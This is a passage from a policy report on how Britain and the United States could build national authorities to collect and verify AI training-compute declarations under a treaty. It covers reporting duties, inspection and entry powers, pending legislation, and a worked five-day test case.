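Two parliamentary committees have asked for powers closer to this. Woollacott (2026) reported in September, in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain. A broad reading of "supply chain" would include the data centre owners whom the EU's AI Act leaves out. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training, among other powers. The regulator would need to know about a training run to pause it, so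 this power would probably require a duty to report large runs.

### ControlAI's draft bill

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out such duties in detail. Its main purpose is to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Offenders could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bill would also make it a crime to pursue AI systems that largely carry out AI research by themselves. A government that rejected these bans could still adopt the bill's monitoring powers.

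The monitoring starts with suppliers of compute. The Home Secretary would designate suppliers, giving priority to those with a significant national share, and publish a register of them. Each designated supplier would have to record its customers, how much compute they receive and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. It would also file regular returns stating its total capacity and each large customer's share. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its compute to commit an offence under the bill.

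Such a return would be quite close to a treaty declaration. In the earlier worked example, it could show that one customer had 20,000 chips for 90 days. At full speed those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly three times the treaty's threshold, so an official would know at once that the run needed checking. The run would exceed the threshold if the chips averaged more than about 32 per cent of full speed. The return would not include their actual average, which someone would have to get from the data centre's logs.

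The bill would also let an inspector authorised by the Home Secretary enter any premises except a home at a reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and demand access to an AI system for testing. The inspector could forbid the company to watch or record the tests. Designated suppliers could be inspected even if no offence was suspected, and anyone who obstructed an inspector could go to prison for two years. The Home Secretary could also issue a preservation notice, which would stop a data centre from deleting its logs after a run ends, or a suspension notice, which would halt a specified activity.

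However, the bill does not create a new authority. It gives all these powers to the Home Secretary, who may designate a public authority to exercise the enforcement powers. The supplier register and the returns would stay with the Home Office, so the inspectors might work for one body and depend on another for the figures. ControlAI had earlier proposed the simpler option of making UK AISI an independent regulator under the science department. A companion briefing from ControlAI recommended the same for other countries' AI safety institutes.

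The bill would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a treaty with inspection and enforcement arrangements, but it would have to be amended before it could implement one. Its inspections would check compliance with the bill itself. Officials could use what they learned only for the bill's purposes or in criminal cases, which would make it hard to send a company's return to a treaty organisation.

### How the United States divided the work

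American practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a divided authority can work. The Commerce Department checks and combines the declarations it receives from chemical companies, and the State Department sends the result to the OPCW.

The OPCW begins an inspection by notifying the State Department. The Commerce Department then alerts the company and leads the American team at the plant. If the owner refuses entry, the team needs a warrant. The State Department handles any dispute between the United States and the OPCW, and the FBI handles any suspected crime.

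For military sites, the Defense Department prepares the declarations and its Defense Threat Reduction Agency escorts the inspectors. The Convention makes some role of this kind necessary. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that a state is responsible for chemical weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, including its military bases abroad, whoever owns the weapons. An AI treaty with the same wording would make Britain responsible for an American company's chips in a British data centre and for computers at a British base overseas. A civilian regulator could deal with the data centre but would need the defence ministry's help at the base.

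The Convention requires at least 120 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at an ordinary organic chemical plant, the same five days as in the test case. American agencies have therefore had to coordinate visits at about this speed. Their task is easier than an AI authority's would be, though, because the company has normally filed its declaration long before the notice arrives.

Britain's business committee has suggested a similar division between ministers, UK AISI and a regulator. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would provide technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law. A treaty would add the job of dealing with the treaty organisation, and the Foreign Office could take that on. The committee also wants ministers to assess the options for an international treaty, but does not want domestic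 safeguards to wait for one.

### Time and staff

A new authority could take years to start work, but so can an arrangement that divides the job among existing departments, as happened when the United States implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress passed the implementing Act in October 1998. The order assigning most of the tasks followed in June 1999, and the Commerce Department published its regulations that December. International inspectors first visited American commercial plants in May 2000, about 19 months after the Act and three years after the treaty took effect.

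New bodies have a mixed record of starting work quickly. India's chemical weapons authority waited until 2005 for most of its 2000 Act to take effect, and the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers two years after the AI Act entered into force. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, three months after President Ford signed the law that created it. It could start so soon because it took over regulatory staff from the Atomic Energy Commission.

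A government could also give a minister temporary powers while it sets up the new body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* mentions this option and suggests that Britain may eventually need a regulator for safety issues specific to frontier AI. ControlAI's bill would work similarly. It would take effect three months after becoming law, and the Home Secretary would designate an authority later. Three months is optimistic, because ministers would still have to write regulations and find inspectors. But an authority with a few borrowed officials and a legal right to demand records could answer some of the treaty organisation's questions long before it was fully staffed.

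Hiring engineers for a new regulator may be harder than passing the law to create it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has brought talented technical staff into government despite paying less than private companies. A new regulator would compete for the same people, but it would not need many of them. Auditors can compare a declaration with a data centre's customer records, and engineers who have run data centres can read the centre's logs. The regulator would need people who understand training runs mainly for disputed cases, and could borrow them from the institute.

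Britain could avoid most of the recruitment by turning UK AISI into the regulator, as ControlAI once proposed. The regulator would keep AISI's expert staff, but developers might stop talking to them freely.

### Whether enforcement would end cooperation

If UK AISI's staff could impose fines, a company's lawyers would want to approve every answer its engineers gave. The company might still comply with formal demands, but it would have a reason to stop volunteering problems nobody had asked about, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to hear about.

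Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues for a new regulator but accepts that this is a serious concern. Ritchie would keep the regulator and the institute separate, with strict limits on what they tell each other. Ritchie says financial services solved a similar problem decades ago, but does not describe the arrangement. Ritchie's more useful example is that developers already trust UK AISI not to pass their confidential information to the competition regulator, the CMA, or the communications regulator, Ofcom. But neither body was set up to regulate frontier model safety, so developers have had less reason to worry about a leak to them than they would about a leak to the new regulator.

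Ritchie also doubts that voluntary cooperation will last. Companies may become less willing to share models as the models become more dangerous. If the institute warns a company about a new risk and the company does nothing, the warning could help someone sue the company for negligence. These are predictions, and Ritchie gives no example of a company withdrawing for either reason.

The events of September 2026 give this argument some support. UK AISI missed pre-release testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had no frontier AI regulator that could have deterred the company from sharing the model. The institute's lack of powers had not protected its access. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. Enforcement powers might well give developers a further reason to withhold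 models, however.

The potential loss also depends on where the developers are. If the United States turned its own testing institute into a regulator, it could make up for lost goodwill with legal demands, because the leading American developers are within its jurisdiction. Britain would find it much harder to enforce a demand for a model held in California, so it has a stronger reason to keep its institute separate from any enforcer.

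The regulator needs the institute's help to check a company's figures, so a strict barrier between the two bodies would create a problem for the treaty. The government could instead let the regulator share information with the institute, but not let the institute pass on anything it had learned from voluntary testing. The regulator could then send a data centre's logs to the institute's engineers and ask whether 30 per cent utilisation was plausible. To reassure developers, engineers who had tested the company's models would not work on the case.

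Under this arrangement, however, if voluntary testing led the institute to suspect a false declaration, it could not tell the regulator. A government could make an exception for suspected treaty violations, but developers would then have the same reason for caution that the barrier was meant to remove. I expect developers would accept a narrow exception more readily if the law spelled it out before they shared anything.

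### Losing information between offices

A divided authority can fail even when each part does its job. For example, a diplomat might promise inspectors a visit without knowing that the regulator has not yet obtained a warrant. The two officials are more likely to work together in a single authority, although large organisations also lose information internally.

The usual remedy is to make one official responsible for each case and give that person access to every office's file on it. The law must allow this. ControlAI's bill, for example, lets ministers arrange information sharing between the Home Secretary and a designated authority, but a treaty law would also have to cover the Foreign Office and the institute. In November, Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. The committee could settle in advance which department does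 what, but it would be much too slow to manage an individual case with a five-day deadline.

### The test case in Slough

Suppose the data centre is in Slough, west of London, and Parliament has passed a law containing the inspection powers from ControlAI's bill and the changes a treaty would require. The treaty organisation's question arrives on a Monday.

If Britain has a single new authority, its officials can order the data centre's owner to preserve the logs that afternoon and demand the developer's declaration by Wednesday. On Tuesday they can enter the building and copy the logs without waiting for the developer's lawyers. The authority's engineers then have until Thursday to test the utilisation figure, and international inspectors can enter on Friday. But if the authority has only two engineers and both are busy with another case, it may have to forward a figure that nobody has checked.

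With a divided authority, the question reaches the Foreign Office, which passes it to the regulator. The regulator obtains the logs and sends them to UK AISI, whose engineers return their opinion. The regulator then sends its finding to the Foreign Office, which forwards it to the treaty organisation. That makes four handovers, and if each took a day, only one day would remain for the work. The regulator could save most of that time by taking an institute engineer to Slough on Tuesday and by receiving the treaty organisation's question at the same time as the Foreign Office.

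## Whether reporting can be compelled: the United States

Parliament could legislate for data centres in Britain, but many of the developers whose reports an AI treaty would most need are in the United States. CAISI, the US evaluation institute, already tests their models but cannot make the developers report anything. Until Congress passed a law requiring reports, a US national authority would have to rely on older statutes. Two presidents have already used such statutes on AI companies, with mixed results.

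### An institute inside a standards agency

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. The Biden administration created CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "Safety" out of its name in June 2025, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made it the industry's main point of contact in government and gave it the tasks of reaching voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessing foreign systems.

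The autumn 2026 renaming replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are otherwise almost the same as in 2025. One is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This task would not strictly conflict with a national authority's work, because a treaty the United States had joined would not be foreign regulation. Other members might still doubt how hard such an office would press an American developer on behalf of an organisation abroad.

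Five developers have agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often remove a model's safeguards for these tests. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which would help an authority that had to handle secret material.

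The agreements provide for sharing information, but NIST's announcement mentions no duty to report chips, dates or utilisation for a training run. UK AISI's agreements have the same gap.

### Under White House direction

CAISSI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left within days of his appointment in April. The White House had discovered that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, held talks with Anthropic's executives in June about restoring the models that the Commerce Department had blocked, according to Politico reporting cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* Fall resigned in July. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) quotes no reason for his departure but reports a department official's claim that the appointment had always been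 temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISSI's acting head since then.

CAISSI's public work also shrank. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The order did not stop every report at once, since NIST's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In July the White House also left CAISSI out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department took part (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*).

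On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to CNA's summary of the report, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISSI about six months earlier, and a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In a similar Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two former officials said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports rely on anonymous officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

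Critics fear that the White House will change or hide findings that the industry dislikes. In the longer version of the story from América TeVé, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, adds that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, which lets it decide in secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* offers some evidence for this. It reports that in November Cairncross's office refused to release key documents about the government's voluntary testing scheme, although it had reached an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them.

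Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money, which would matter to an office with $10 million a year. The argument has some merit, since a unit of NIST cannot give other departments orders. But the events of 2026 offer it little support so far. According to The Information, Kratsios and Cairncross received their invitation in the spring, and since then CAISSI has lost a director, stopped publishing and missed Gold Eagle. The move of its senior officials may yet change that.

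For a treaty, CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House is a bigger problem than its closeness to the White House. If Congress placed CAISSI in the White House by law, the law could specify who may give it instructions and require them in writing. When staff report informally, an adviser can suggest by telephone that a utilisation figure of 30 per cent looks right without Congress or the treaty organisation ever finding out.

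### The reporting rule of 2024

The United States once required AI companies to report their training runs. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The company had to describe its training activities, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and submit the results of its safety tests. Anyone who owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order therefore covered data centre owners, whom the EU's AI Act and the Chinese filing rules leave out.

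Biden's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to demand reports and records, and to inspect premises, when needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence. The Commerce Department had long used the section for compulsory surveys of industries such as semiconductors. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun using it on the developers of the most powerful AI systems.

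The department proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required each company with a training run or cluster above the thresholds, or with plans for one in the next six months, to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter. The bureau, which also collects chemical companies' declarations, would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up.

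This is the closest an American agency has come to designing a treaty declaration, but it would have missed the test case. The hypothetical run would have reached 10²⁶ operations only if the chips had averaged about 64 per cent of full speed. The cluster would also have fallen below the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, because its 20,000 chips can together perform only 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of that. A treaty with a lower threshold would need lower figures, and even the shorter of the two deadlines for answers is longer than the authority's five days.

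Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. The Defense Production Act did not change, so another president could issue a similar order without asking Congress. That makes the Act the best existing power for an AI treaty, but it is unreliable because the next president could revoke the order immediately.

The Act has other weaknesses. Wilfully refusing to report carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, though an executive would take the prison term seriously. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. And critics of the 2023 order said that Congress wrote the law to secure defence supplies, not to supervise software companies. Their objection would be stronger if the government collected the reports to send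 to a foreign organisation, because it could hardly describe that as a study of the American defence industry.

### Three other powers

Export control law has been the most forceful legal tool in practice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the export of technology and its release to foreign nationals inside the country. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the department issued its June 2026 directive to Anthropic after another company reported a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN learned that the company was Amazon. Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

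Eighteen days later the department withdrew the controls. Lutnick wrote in a letter, described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and tell it about any malicious activity. So the government did obtain a promise to report, but it did so by bargaining with one company that had lost its customers, and the promise does not cover compute.

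The law can also reach computers overseas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in foreign data centres. The rule could help an authority trace a training run that a company had moved abroad. The law has a gap at home, because American staff who train a model in an American data centre and share it with nobody else export nothing. Most large developers employ foreign engineers, so the department would usually have some grounds to act, but threatening to lock out a company's staff is poorly suited to collecting a routine form.

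Emergency economic powers have a similar gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and require anyone involved to report on them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using this power to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such a rule would cover foreign developers who rent American data centres, but not American developers. The president must also renew the emergency every year, so using this power to run a treaty would mean repeatedly declaring a threat from countries that had joined it.

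The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has the broadest power to demand information. Section 6(b) of its founding Act lets it order almost any business to file special reports, even when it doesn't suspect an offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments in AI companies. Section 6(b) would cover both developers and data centre owners.

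Its main weakness is that it is slow. The FTC gave those five companies 45 days to reply. If a company ignores an order, the FTC sends a notice of default, and a penalty of a few hundred dollars a day begins 30 days later. The FTC can go to court sooner, but that also takes time. Under a separate law on government paperwork, the FTC also needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. This would not hold up questions to a handful of frontier developers, but it could delay questions to data centre owners. A company could also argue that the size of a training run has little to do with competition or consumers.

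### The order of June 2026

In his own order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked for access to models rather than the reports on training that Biden had sought. Less than two weeks earlier, he had declined to sign a version that would have given the government 90 days with each model before release. The final order gives it up to 30 days, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

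The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. After consulting the National Cyber Director and others, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then show it to the government before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to have a meaningful part in the reviews because of its technical experts.

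Participation under the executive order is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). This would not prevent a treaty from requiring companies to report training runs, because reporting a run is different from asking permission for it, and the order does not affect powers under other laws.

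In practice, companies may feel less free than the order suggests. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine worried that officials would use the review period to extract concessions. Within weeks, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although it said that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". A treaty authority could use the same pressure, but it could not assure other states that companies would comply again.

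The classified benchmark would work poorly in a treaty. A developer has to know before it starts training whether it must file a declaration, and it cannot work that out from a secret test of the finished model. Other members also could not tell whether the United States was applying the test evenly. A published compute threshold would avoid both problems.

In September Trump and leading AI companies also agreed to a voluntary accord on self-policing. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent board, which will assess compliance, to meet by 31 January 2027. Audited records would make a declaration easier to check. As of early November, however, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

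### Bills in Congress

Two bills would put CAISSI into law, which would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to abolish or remake, but neither would make it a regulator. The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, would have CAISSI assess AI systems using information that is public or volunteered by companies. The bill gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority. It also allows only the company and CAISSI to see the company's confidential material, so CAISSI could not forward a confidential declaration even to the State Department.

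The House bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, with a doubled budget and another new name for the centre, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew the right number.

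Other bills would impose duties on companies. The main ones appear below, as described in MeriTalk, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Bill | Duty on companies | Strongest government power | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA the model and information about its training before release | Delay release until the company follows the NSA's recommendations | With two House committees |
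| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents and undergo independent audits | Suspend development, release or internal use in an emergency | A sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut systems down | Order a shutdown, with fines of $20 million a day for defiance | With a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Bar the release of superintelligence | Introduced in both houses |

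None of these descriptions includes a duty to report a training run because of how much compute it used. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, since it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. The run in the test case used 43.2 million chip-hours, so it would pass that mark at any price above about $2.31 per chip-hour, though the company could dispute the price much as it disputes utilisation. But the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which excludes any newly trained model.

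The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would require more of the information that a declaration contains. Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological abilities. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. An intelligence agency has both, but foreign inspectors would be wary of being hosted by one.

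Democrats won both houses in the November elections. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants a vote on it before then. He joins his party's House leadership in January, which should help if he has to reintroduce it.

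The FRONTIER Act is less settled than it looked in the summer. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, published an outline of a new version that would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte, the other author, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any of this legislation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. On the reported election results, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A modest duty to report would attract more Republican votes than a licensing system, and Trump might not veto it.

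### The test case in Virginia

Suppose the data centre is in northern Virginia, the developer is American, and the treaty organisation sends its question after the Senate has approved the treaty but before Congress has passed a law to implement it. The United States was in that position with the Chemical Weapons Convention for about 18 months after ratifying it in 1997.

CAISI can telephone the developer that morning. If the company is just late, its declaration may arrive on Tuesday. If its lawyers have doubts, the Commerce Department can send a compulsory survey under the Defense Production Act to the developer and the data centre's owner. The lawyers will answer that the survey serves a treaty rather than a defence study, and no court is likely to settle the point by Friday. An FTC order would take even longer.

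The remaining option is export controls. Lutnick could threaten to bar the developer's foreign employees from its newest model, and after what happened to Anthropic, the company would probably file its report within a day. But each threat would be a political decision, and a president who did not want the treaty organisation to learn about the run could decline to make it.

If the American AI Security Act were in force and the company were about to release the model, the NSA might already hold the training information, and an analyst could look up the declared compute on Monday afternoon. The analyst would not have to wait for the NSA to finish its review, because the company hands over the information at the start. To test the utilisation figure, the analyst would still need the data centre's logs, which the owner could refuse to supply because the bill puts its duties on developers.

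If the company plans to keep the model for its own use, it has no release to clear, so the NSA has no record of the model. Congress could fix this by starting the duty to report at the training run and extending it to whoever owns the computers, as Biden's order did in 2023.

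## Whether the authority can enter premises

If developers had to report compute, an American authority would have their figures, but someone would still have to go to the data centre to check them. Most existing AI bodies could not do that. UK AISI and its American counterpart have no power of entry, the EU AI Office has none for models, and the CAC's inspections cover services, not training runs. But other regulators have a right to enter company premises, and some countries' chemical weapons laws also let foreign inspectors in. An AI inspection law could copy a good deal from both.

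### Entry powers in data protection and platform law

A law on entry must specify how much suspicion officials need before entering, how much notice they must give, whether a judge must approve, and what they may examine. It also needs a penalty for refusal.

British data protection law offers two routes into premises. One is the "assessment notice", which the regulator can send under the *Data Protection Act 2018* to an organisation that handles personal data. The regulator was the Information Commissioner until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over. The notice can require the organisation to admit officials, show them documents and equipment, explain what they are shown and supply copies. The regulator doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing, but the organisation need not comply until the time for an appeal has passed, and an appeal suspends the notice. If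 the regulator declares the matter urgent, the organisation still gets seven days. The regulator can shorten that only if it reasonably suspects a breach or an offence and explains why it cannot wait.

Appeals can stall an inquiry for a year or more. In November 2017 the UK Independence Party appealed against a demand for written information from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). A tribunal dismissed the appeal in July 2018, and the party appealed again. A year after the first appeal, that part of the ICO's inquiry was still at a standstill, according to its report *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018).

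The other route is a warrant under Schedule 15 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The regulator must convince a judge that it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offence and to expect evidence on the premises, or that the organisation has disobeyed an assessment notice. Normally the regulator must first give the occupier seven days' notice and be unreasonably refused, and the occupier can oppose the warrant in court. The judge can waive these steps if access is urgent or a warning would defeat the purpose of entry.

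Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has similar powers over online platforms and search engines. Schedule 12 of the Online Safety Act (*OFCOM's powers of entry, inspection and audit*) allows it to enter without a warrant on seven days' notice, or carry out a longer audit on 28 days' notice. To get a warrant, it must suspect a breach. Ofcom said during consultation that it expected to use these powers less often than written demands, and its final guidance reserves entry for exceptional cases, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act*. It can also fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*), so most companies have a strong reason to answer its written demands.

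In the EU, Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets every national data protection authority enter companies' premises and examine their data-processing equipment, but leaves the procedure to other EU or national law. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, may enter between six in the morning and nine at night after informing the local prosecutor. If the occupier objects, the CNIL needs a judge's permission. If the matter is urgent or someone might destroy evidence, the CNIL can get that permission beforehand, and the occupier then cannot object.

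The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission powers over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 69, officials can demand access to a company's algorithms and computer systems and require staff to explain them on the record. The Commission may also inspect other businesses that could reasonably know about a suspected breach. The same wording in an AI law would cover a data centre's owner.

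| Power | Suspicion needed | Notice to occupier | Judge's approval | What officials may examine | If the occupier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection, assessment notice | None | Until the appeal period ends; 7 days if urgent; less with suspicion | No | Specified documents and equipment, with copies | Fine or warrant |
| UK data protection, warrant | Breach, offence or disobeyed notice | 7 days, unless waived | Yes | Any relevant material; may test equipment and seize documents | Reasonable force, prosecution |
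| Ofcom, without a warrant | None | 7 days | No | Documents and equipment, with copies | Warrant, or up to 2 years in prison |
| Ofcom, with a warrant | Breach | Usually 7 days beforehand, unless urgent or self-defeating | Yes | Also data accessible from the premises; may seize equipment | Reasonable force, up to 2 years in prison |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Left to other law | Left to other law | Left to other law | Premises and data-processing equipment | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
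| France, CNIL | None | No fixed period | If the occupier objects, or for a visit without a right to object | Documents, programs and data, with copies | Up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine |
| Digital Services Act, Article 69 | None for the platform itself | No fixed period | If national law requires it | Records, algorithms and computer systems, with copies | Fine of up to 1% of turnover, police help |

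### The Cambridge Analytica search

The ICO's best-known search, of Cambridge Analytica's offices, shows how long entry can take when a company politely resists. Cambridge Analytica was a London political consultancy that had acquired Facebook profile data collected through a personality quiz and used some of it to target American voters. The judge who heard the warrant application set out the dates in *The Information Commissioner's Office -v- SCL Elections Ltd* (Leonard, 2018). SCL Elections was the company behind the consultancy.

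On 7 March 2018 the ICO demanded access to the company's premises at midday on 15 March. The company replied on 14 March that it wanted to help but needed time, and on 15 March it promised documents by 29 March. The ICO rejected that timetable on 16 March and said its staff would come on 21 March. The company kept offering documents without agreeing to a visit. On the evening of 19 March the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced on television that she would apply for a warrant.

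In its statement of 20 March, printed in Legal IT Insider's *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems* (2018), the ICO accused Cambridge Analytica of missing the deadline to respond. The company told reporters that it had been "fully compliant and proactive", according to The Independent. By Leonard's dates, the company had written before the original deadline but had not agreed to let anyone in.

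The application was then delayed because it went first to a High Court judge, who asked whether he could hear it, as the law at the time mentioned only circuit and district judges. Leonard, a circuit judge, granted the warrant late on Friday 23 March. ICO staff entered at eight that evening, 16 days after the first demand, and left at three in the morning.

The company had argued that it had already erased the data. Leonard held that the ICO needed only reasonable grounds to suspect that traces remained. But he would not let the ICO's lawyer widen the application during the hearing from the two data protection principles it named to all of them. An AI authority that drafted an application in a hurry could get a warrant that didn't cover the records it needed.

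At one location the ICO found disconnected and physically damaged servers, and analysts had to recover data from their components. The ICO's report gives no date for the damage, so the damage is not evidence that anyone took advantage of the 16 days. In the wider investigation, the ICO gathered 700 terabytes of data, some of it from cloud servers and from machines that organisations handed over voluntarily. It was still working through this material in November.

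The results were modest given the effort. The company pleaded guilty to ignoring a separate order from the ICO and was fined £15,000, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The ICO 1-0 Cambridge Analytica* (2019). When the ICO closed the investigation, it concluded that the company had exaggerated its techniques and that they were probably inaccurate (ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*).

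### Entry within five days

In the test case, the treaty organisation wants inspectors in the building by Friday. An authority that followed the same steps and gave seven days' notice on a Monday could not enter until the following Monday, so it would miss the deadline before it reached a court.

The ICO could have moved faster. Leonard pointed out that it never tried the exception for urgent cases, which would have let it apply without warning the company. Parliament has also removed one cause of delay by allowing High Court judges to issue these warrants under the 2018 Act. If the authority applied on Monday under the exception, it might have a warrant by Tuesday or Wednesday. The ICO's application took three days, from 20 to 23 March, even though the case was front-page news.

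But the British fast routes depend on suspicion or on an earlier refusal. In the test case, a question from the treaty organisation would not by itself give a judge reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. An AI law therefore needs a ground for entry that does not require suspicion of a breach, like the one in chemical weapons laws.

### Laws that already admit treaty inspectors

Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* lets a national inspector and an OPCW inspector enter a declared plant together, with the operator's consent or a magistrate's warrant. The magistrate need only be satisfied, on sworn information, that the inspection is reasonably necessary for an international compliance purpose. The warrant must specify a period for entry that accords with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors can stay for up to 24 hours at an ordinary organic chemical plant and up to 96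 hours at plants handling certain more dangerous chemicals, unless the minister extends the visit.

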